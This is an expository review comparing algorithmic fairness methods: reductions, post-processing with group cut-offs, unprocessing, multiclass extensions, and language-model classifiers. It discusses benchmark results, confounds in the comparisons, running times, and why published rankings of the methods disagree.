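Agarwal and colleagues trained classifiers on a random three-quarters of each data set and measured error and disparity on the rest. Their base learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. They compared the reduction with post-processing by group cut-offs and, under demographic parity, also with reweighing and relabeling. They gave every method the protected attribute A as a feature. They ran the reduction at many tolerances between 0.1 and 10 percentage points, which produced a curve of trade-offs between error and disparity.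 In the main results, each of the other methods produced a single point.

Error varied much less than disparity. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although error rose noticeably on the Dutch data. The reduction matched or beat the other three methods on test data, within statistical uncertainty. Relabeling often produced a classifier with higher error and higher disparity than another method's. Reweighing lost little accuracy for the disparity it removed, but it often left substantial disparity, as expected, since it includes no check on the resulting classifier. Post-processing reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero on the test data, but its error was sometimes higher than the reduction's at a similarly small disparity.

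Grid search kept up with exponentiated gradient on the test data, although it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data.

To make the comparison fairer, an appendix tested the pre-processing methods with their weights or label changes applied at partial strength, so that they too produced curves of accuracy against fairness. The reduction still matched or beat them on test data.

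The finding about post-processing is weaker than it looks, because a disparity that is statistically indistinguishable from zero may still be a few percentage points. The COMPAS test set had about 1,980 people. If 500 of them share a group and a label, the standard error of their selection rate is up to 2.2 percentage points. Leaving a small disparity can lower the classification error, as it does for the bank with 320 customers.

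### Unequal tolerances and unequal models

Cruz and Hardt (2023, formally published in 2024) argue that two confounds distort comparisons of this kind. One is that the methods are run at different tolerances. Most fairness methods reach only approximate equality, but researchers usually ran post-processing at exact equality because popular software offered no other setting. Cruz and Hardt developed a linear program for approximate equalized odds that lets post-processing use the same tolerance as the other methods.

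The other confound is the base model. If one method starts from boosted trees and another from logistic regression, the first may have lower error only because boosted trees predict better. Two models of the same type can also differ in their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees.

Unprocessing roughly reverses post-processing. It takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and finds the cut-off for each group that minimizes error, with no fairness constraint. The result estimates how accurate that model could have been if it had not been trained for fairness.

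In the bank example, the best post-processed rule under equalized odds approves Blue customers with strong records 71.4% of the time and those with weak records 0% of the time. For Green customers, the rates are 100% and 28.6%. A researcher given only these four percentages can treat them as scores and find the most accurate cut-off for each group, which is anywhere below 71.4% for Blue and between 28.6% and 100% for Green. These cut-offs approve customers with strong records and reject those with weak ones. Unprocessing thus recovers the bank's original rule, with its 25% error and original disparity.

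Unprocessing all the models makes their accuracies comparable. A researcher can then post-process the most accurate one to any disparity tolerance and compare it with another model that has the same disparity.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios. Five scenarios used large US census data sets with four racial groups, five used the same data with only the two largest groups, and one used a health survey with three groups. In each scenario, they trained 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, each with 50 random choices of hyperparameters. The learners were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. The fairness methods included both reductions from 2018, FairGBM (a version of boosted trees with built-in fairness constraints), and two pre-processing methods, learned fair representations and a method that removes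 correlation between the features and the protected attribute.

For each census data set, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. On another 20%, unprocess every model and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. On the same 20%, find the best group cut-offs for the selected model at every tolerance, in steps of one percentage point.
4. On the last 20%, compare these versions of one model with all 1,000 original models.

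In every scenario, the post-processed versions of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. If anything, the procedure favors the other models, because some of the 1,000 models evaluated on the test data will do well by luck, whereas the post-processed model was chosen beforehand.

Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best, and neither consistently beat the other. The pre-processing methods did poorly. Learned fair representations could remove most of the disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

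The most accurate model was always a set of boosted trees, but on three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method produced that model.

| Prediction task | People | How the most accurate model was trained |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary training |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Ordinary training |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | After removing correlation with race |
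| Change of address | 0.6 million | Grid search reduction |
| Employment | 2.3 million | After removing correlation with race |

In these three cases, post-processing started from scores that a fairness method had produced, so the study doesn't quite show that ordinary training followed by group cut-offs is always best. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may predict better because they use far more computation. They also cite research where fairness constraints made models more robust to wrong labels or changes in the population.

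On the income data, models trained for fairness and ordinary models seem to produce similar scores. Unprocessing raised the accuracy and disparity of models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM to about the levels of ordinary models, and post-processing lowered both for ordinary models. Training for fairness on these data seems mainly to have changed which people fell on each side of the cut-off, and a user can change that after training.

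The evidence is weaker for small data sets. The health survey had only 49,075 people, and its confidence intervals were wide. Cruz and Hardt note that scores learned from less data may be further from the true probabilities, which could weaken post-processing. They tested the methods only on tabular data, not images or text, and only for equalized odds. Hardt co-invented the post-processing method, but the code and the results for every model are public, so others can check the comparison.

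### Which 2018 conclusions survive

Cruz and Hardt allowed both methods the same tolerance for equalized odds and found no case in 11 scenarios where post-processing had a higher error than the reduction at the same disparity. The claim that it sometimes does therefore does not hold up for equalized odds on data of this kind. They did not test demographic parity, so the 2018 result stands there, but it has the same confound because post-processing again had to achieve exact parity.

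Agarwal and colleagues also noted that the reduction could reach any chosen trade-off between accuracy and fairness, while post-processing could not. The linear program for approximate equalized odds has removed this advantage.

The reduction's advantage over pre-processing looks better supported. Cruz and Hardt tested different pre-processing methods from those tested in 2018, and these also did worse than exponentiated gradient.

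Neither study tested the reduction's other main advantage, that its classifier can make decisions without the protected attribute A. The group cut-offs in the later study require each person's race, so a lender that can't use race in its decisions can't use them, however well they performed.

### Running times

On the income and health-coverage data, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to fit as boosted trees alone. Across all the data sets, the two reductions took between 10 and 100 times as long as the base model. FairGBM added relatively little time, and the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

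The reductions also need more memory, since they keep many fitted models. Cruz and Hardt allocated 64 gigabytes to each reduction run and at least 16 to each of the others. The median run in the whole study took 10 minutes, but the mean was 112 minutes because a minority of slow runs accounted for most of the total running time.

The difference in computing time grows for a user who wants the whole trade-off curve. The most accurate model on the income task had a disparity of 38 points, so a curve in one-point steps from 0 to 38 requires 39 tolerances. Post-processing can produce the results for all 39 from one fitted model, but exponentiated gradient needs a separate run for each. At ten times the base model's fitting time per run, that takes as long as fitting the base model 390 times.

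With a small data set and a simple model, the extra time hardly matters. Boubekraoui and colleagues report that, on a laptop, logistic regression took about 2 seconds by itself and about 10 seconds with a version of exponentiated gradient. They saw no increase in average prediction time.

### Several classes and combined definitions

The 2018 reduction handles yes-or-no predictions. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended it to three or more classes by applying the fairness constraint to every class. Under their version of demographic parity, for example, each group must receive each prediction at the same rate, so nobody has to decide which class counts as the good outcome.

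The learner's costs change accordingly, with each person given one weight per class. The weights start at +1 for the true class and −1 for every other class, and the auditor's multipliers then adjust them. In each round, the person's label is the class with the highest weight if that weight is positive, and the true label otherwise.

The number of constraints rises quickly with the number of classes. With two groups and three classes, demographic parity has 12 constraints and equalized odds has 36, because equalized odds compares the groups for every combination of true and predicted class. With five classes, they have 20 and 100. This growth is manageable because the worst-case number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

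The extension can also enforce both definitions at once, although they conflict when base rates differ. The size of the conflict depends on how well the classifier predicts. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their selection rates is

(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

At the bank, the base rates differ by 25 points. The best rule under equalized odds has a true positive rate of 64.3% and a false positive rate of 35.7%, so the selection rates differ by only 7 points. With a perfect classifier, they would differ by 25 points. Only a poor classifier can therefore come close to satisfying both equalized odds and demographic parity.

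Boubekraoui and colleagues tested their method on seven data sets with several classes and three with two classes. They measured fairness in three ways and counted how often each method was on the Pareto front, meaning that no other method in the comparison did better on one of accuracy and fairness without doing worse on the other. (Their measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines how many positive predictions are right with how many true positives the model finds.)

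With two classes, the combined version was on the front in 7 of 9 cases, compared with 8 for the original reduction under equalized odds and 6 under demographic parity. Combining the definitions gave more consistent results but not better trade-offs overall. The combined version reduced all three measures of disparity on all three data sets, whereas the original reduction under demographic parity widened the gaps in error rates on the Adult data compared with the ordinary model.

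With more than two classes, at least one version of the extension beat plain logistic regression in about 90% of cases. At least one version also beat DEMV, a pre-processing method that resamples the data, in two-thirds of cases. The ranking depended on the base learner: DEMV did best with random forests, while the extension did best with XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees.

A post-processing method for several classes did worse than using no fairness method. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but the method differed from theirs. It was built to satisfy equalized odds and applied to the base model's predictions, and the comparison did not set it to the same tolerance as the other methods. The experiment therefore has the confound that unprocessing and the linear program were designed to remove.

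### Private synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared fairness methods on artificial records. An organization that can't share personal data can measure statistics of the real records, add noise to satisfy differential privacy, and generate artificial records that fit the noisy statistics. Others can then train models on the artificial records without weakening the privacy guarantee.

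Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark compared three pre-processing methods, the two reductions and three post-processing methods. It used the Adult and COMPAS data, census records from Utah, and a data set built to contain bias. They ran the methods with three base learners and 12 levels of privacy, repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, and tested the models on records of real people.

Post-processing did best. The two post-processing methods were the equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues and reject option classification, which changes decisions about people near the cut-off. On a score that combines predictive performance and fairness, the better of these beat the better of the two reductions in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons, and beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8%.

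Exponentiated gradient consistently reduced disparity by a moderate amount, with little loss of accuracy. Grid search usually made little difference. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that post-processing works well here because it corrects the model's outputs directly, while the other methods have to learn a correction from distorted data.

Post-processing also had an advantage at first, because it set its corrections using real records that the other methods didn't have. When the researchers replaced the real records with private synthetic ones, the ranking stayed the same.

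The result is less informative about what the reductions could achieve, because Angelozzi and Arcolezi kept the fairness tolerance fixed across the 25 settings they tried for each. For exponentiated gradient, they varied the maximum number of rounds and the target accuracy ν, which determine how precisely the algorithm solves the game. Tuning made only a modest difference, as expected when the constraint stays the same, and it doesn't show what would happen under a stricter one.

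### Language models against older methods

Some researchers now give rows of a table to a language model as text and ask it to predict the label. The prompt includes a few examples from the training data, chosen to encourage fair predictions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such methods with eight older ones on the Adult, COMPAS and credit-default data.

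On average, the older methods scored 48% to 60% better on fairness, depending on the measure, and 11% higher on accuracy. The study included equalized odds post-processing but not the 2018 reduction, so it doesn't show how the reduction compares with a language model. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those available in late 2026, but Li and colleagues report the same pattern with stronger models.

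Language models trained on the full training set did considerably better than those shown a few examples. But they were not significantly fairer than the older methods in any test, and they predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

Earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to those studies' use of artificially balanced test data, with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. Balancing the test data made the language-model methods look 36% to 138% fairer.

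The bank example shows how balancing can hide disparity. The bank's rule approves 75% of Blue customers and 25% of Green ones, a gap of 50 points. In a balanced sample, half of each group has repaid. The rule's true and false positive rates are still 90% and 50% for Blue, so it approves 70% of Blue customers. The rates for Green are still 50% and 10%, so it approves 30% of Green customers. The measured gap shrinks to 40 points even though the rule is the same. With a perfect classifier, balancing would shrink the gap from 25 points to zero.

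### What software projects use

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, including Fairlearn. Some projects were for learning about fairness, and others addressed real problems in areas such as law, business and health care.

The most common way of reducing disparity was in-processing with fairness constraints, the category that includes the reductions approach. Post-processing was not the usual choice despite its good results in benchmarks, at least in public code. Private lenders and employers may do something different.

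Das and colleagues also studied 4,212 issue reports and comments about the libraries. Developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting and often asked which method to use. Many did not know how to check the outcome after applying a method.

### Why rankings disagree

Some standard data sets are poor tests of fairness. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because earlier research had found measurement bias and features that reveal the label. They also left out the German Credit data, which cover only 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975 and don't let researchers determine each person's sex accurately. Boubekraoui and colleagues still used German Credit with sex as the protected attribute. Another of their data sets contains wines instead of people, with the type of wine as the protected attribute. It can test whether an algorithm equalizes rates, but it has no bearing on discrimination.

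Even a good data set can be too easy a test of fairness methods. When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest racial groups, the most accurate models had disparities below 1 point on two of the five census tasks, which left almost nothing for a fairness method to correct. On the income task, keeping only two groups reduced the disparity from 38 points to 16.

Tuning can favor one method over another. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings for every combination of learner and fairness method, whereas Angelozzi and Arcolezi mostly used default settings. Testing more versions of one method than of another can also favor it. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared three versions of their own method with a single version of DEMV, so their method had three chances to come out best in each case.

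A method with an adjustable tolerance produces a curve of results, but a benchmark that runs it once shows only one point. If that point has a larger disparity and a lower error than a rival's, neither method is better without some way to weigh error against disparity. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's score gives equal weight to the square of the shortfall in predictive performance and the square of the disparity. On this score, a classifier with 80% accuracy can lose up to 2.4 points of accuracy in removing a 10-point disparity without scoring worse, but only 0.1 points in removing a 2-point disparity. A lender that had to keep the disparity below 2 points would rank the methods differently.

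Counting how often each method appears on the Pareto front avoids having to decide how much accuracy a gain in fairness is worth, but a method that does nothing about fairness can still score well. In the two-class tests by Boubekraoui and colleagues, plain logistic regression was on the front in all 9 cases, more often than any fairness method, because it was the most accurate.

Studies also measure disparity differently. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the pooled rate, while Cruz and Hardt compare the groups' rates with each other, which gives larger numbers for the same classifier. A reader who compares figures across papers without converting them could mistake this difference in measurement for a difference between the methods.
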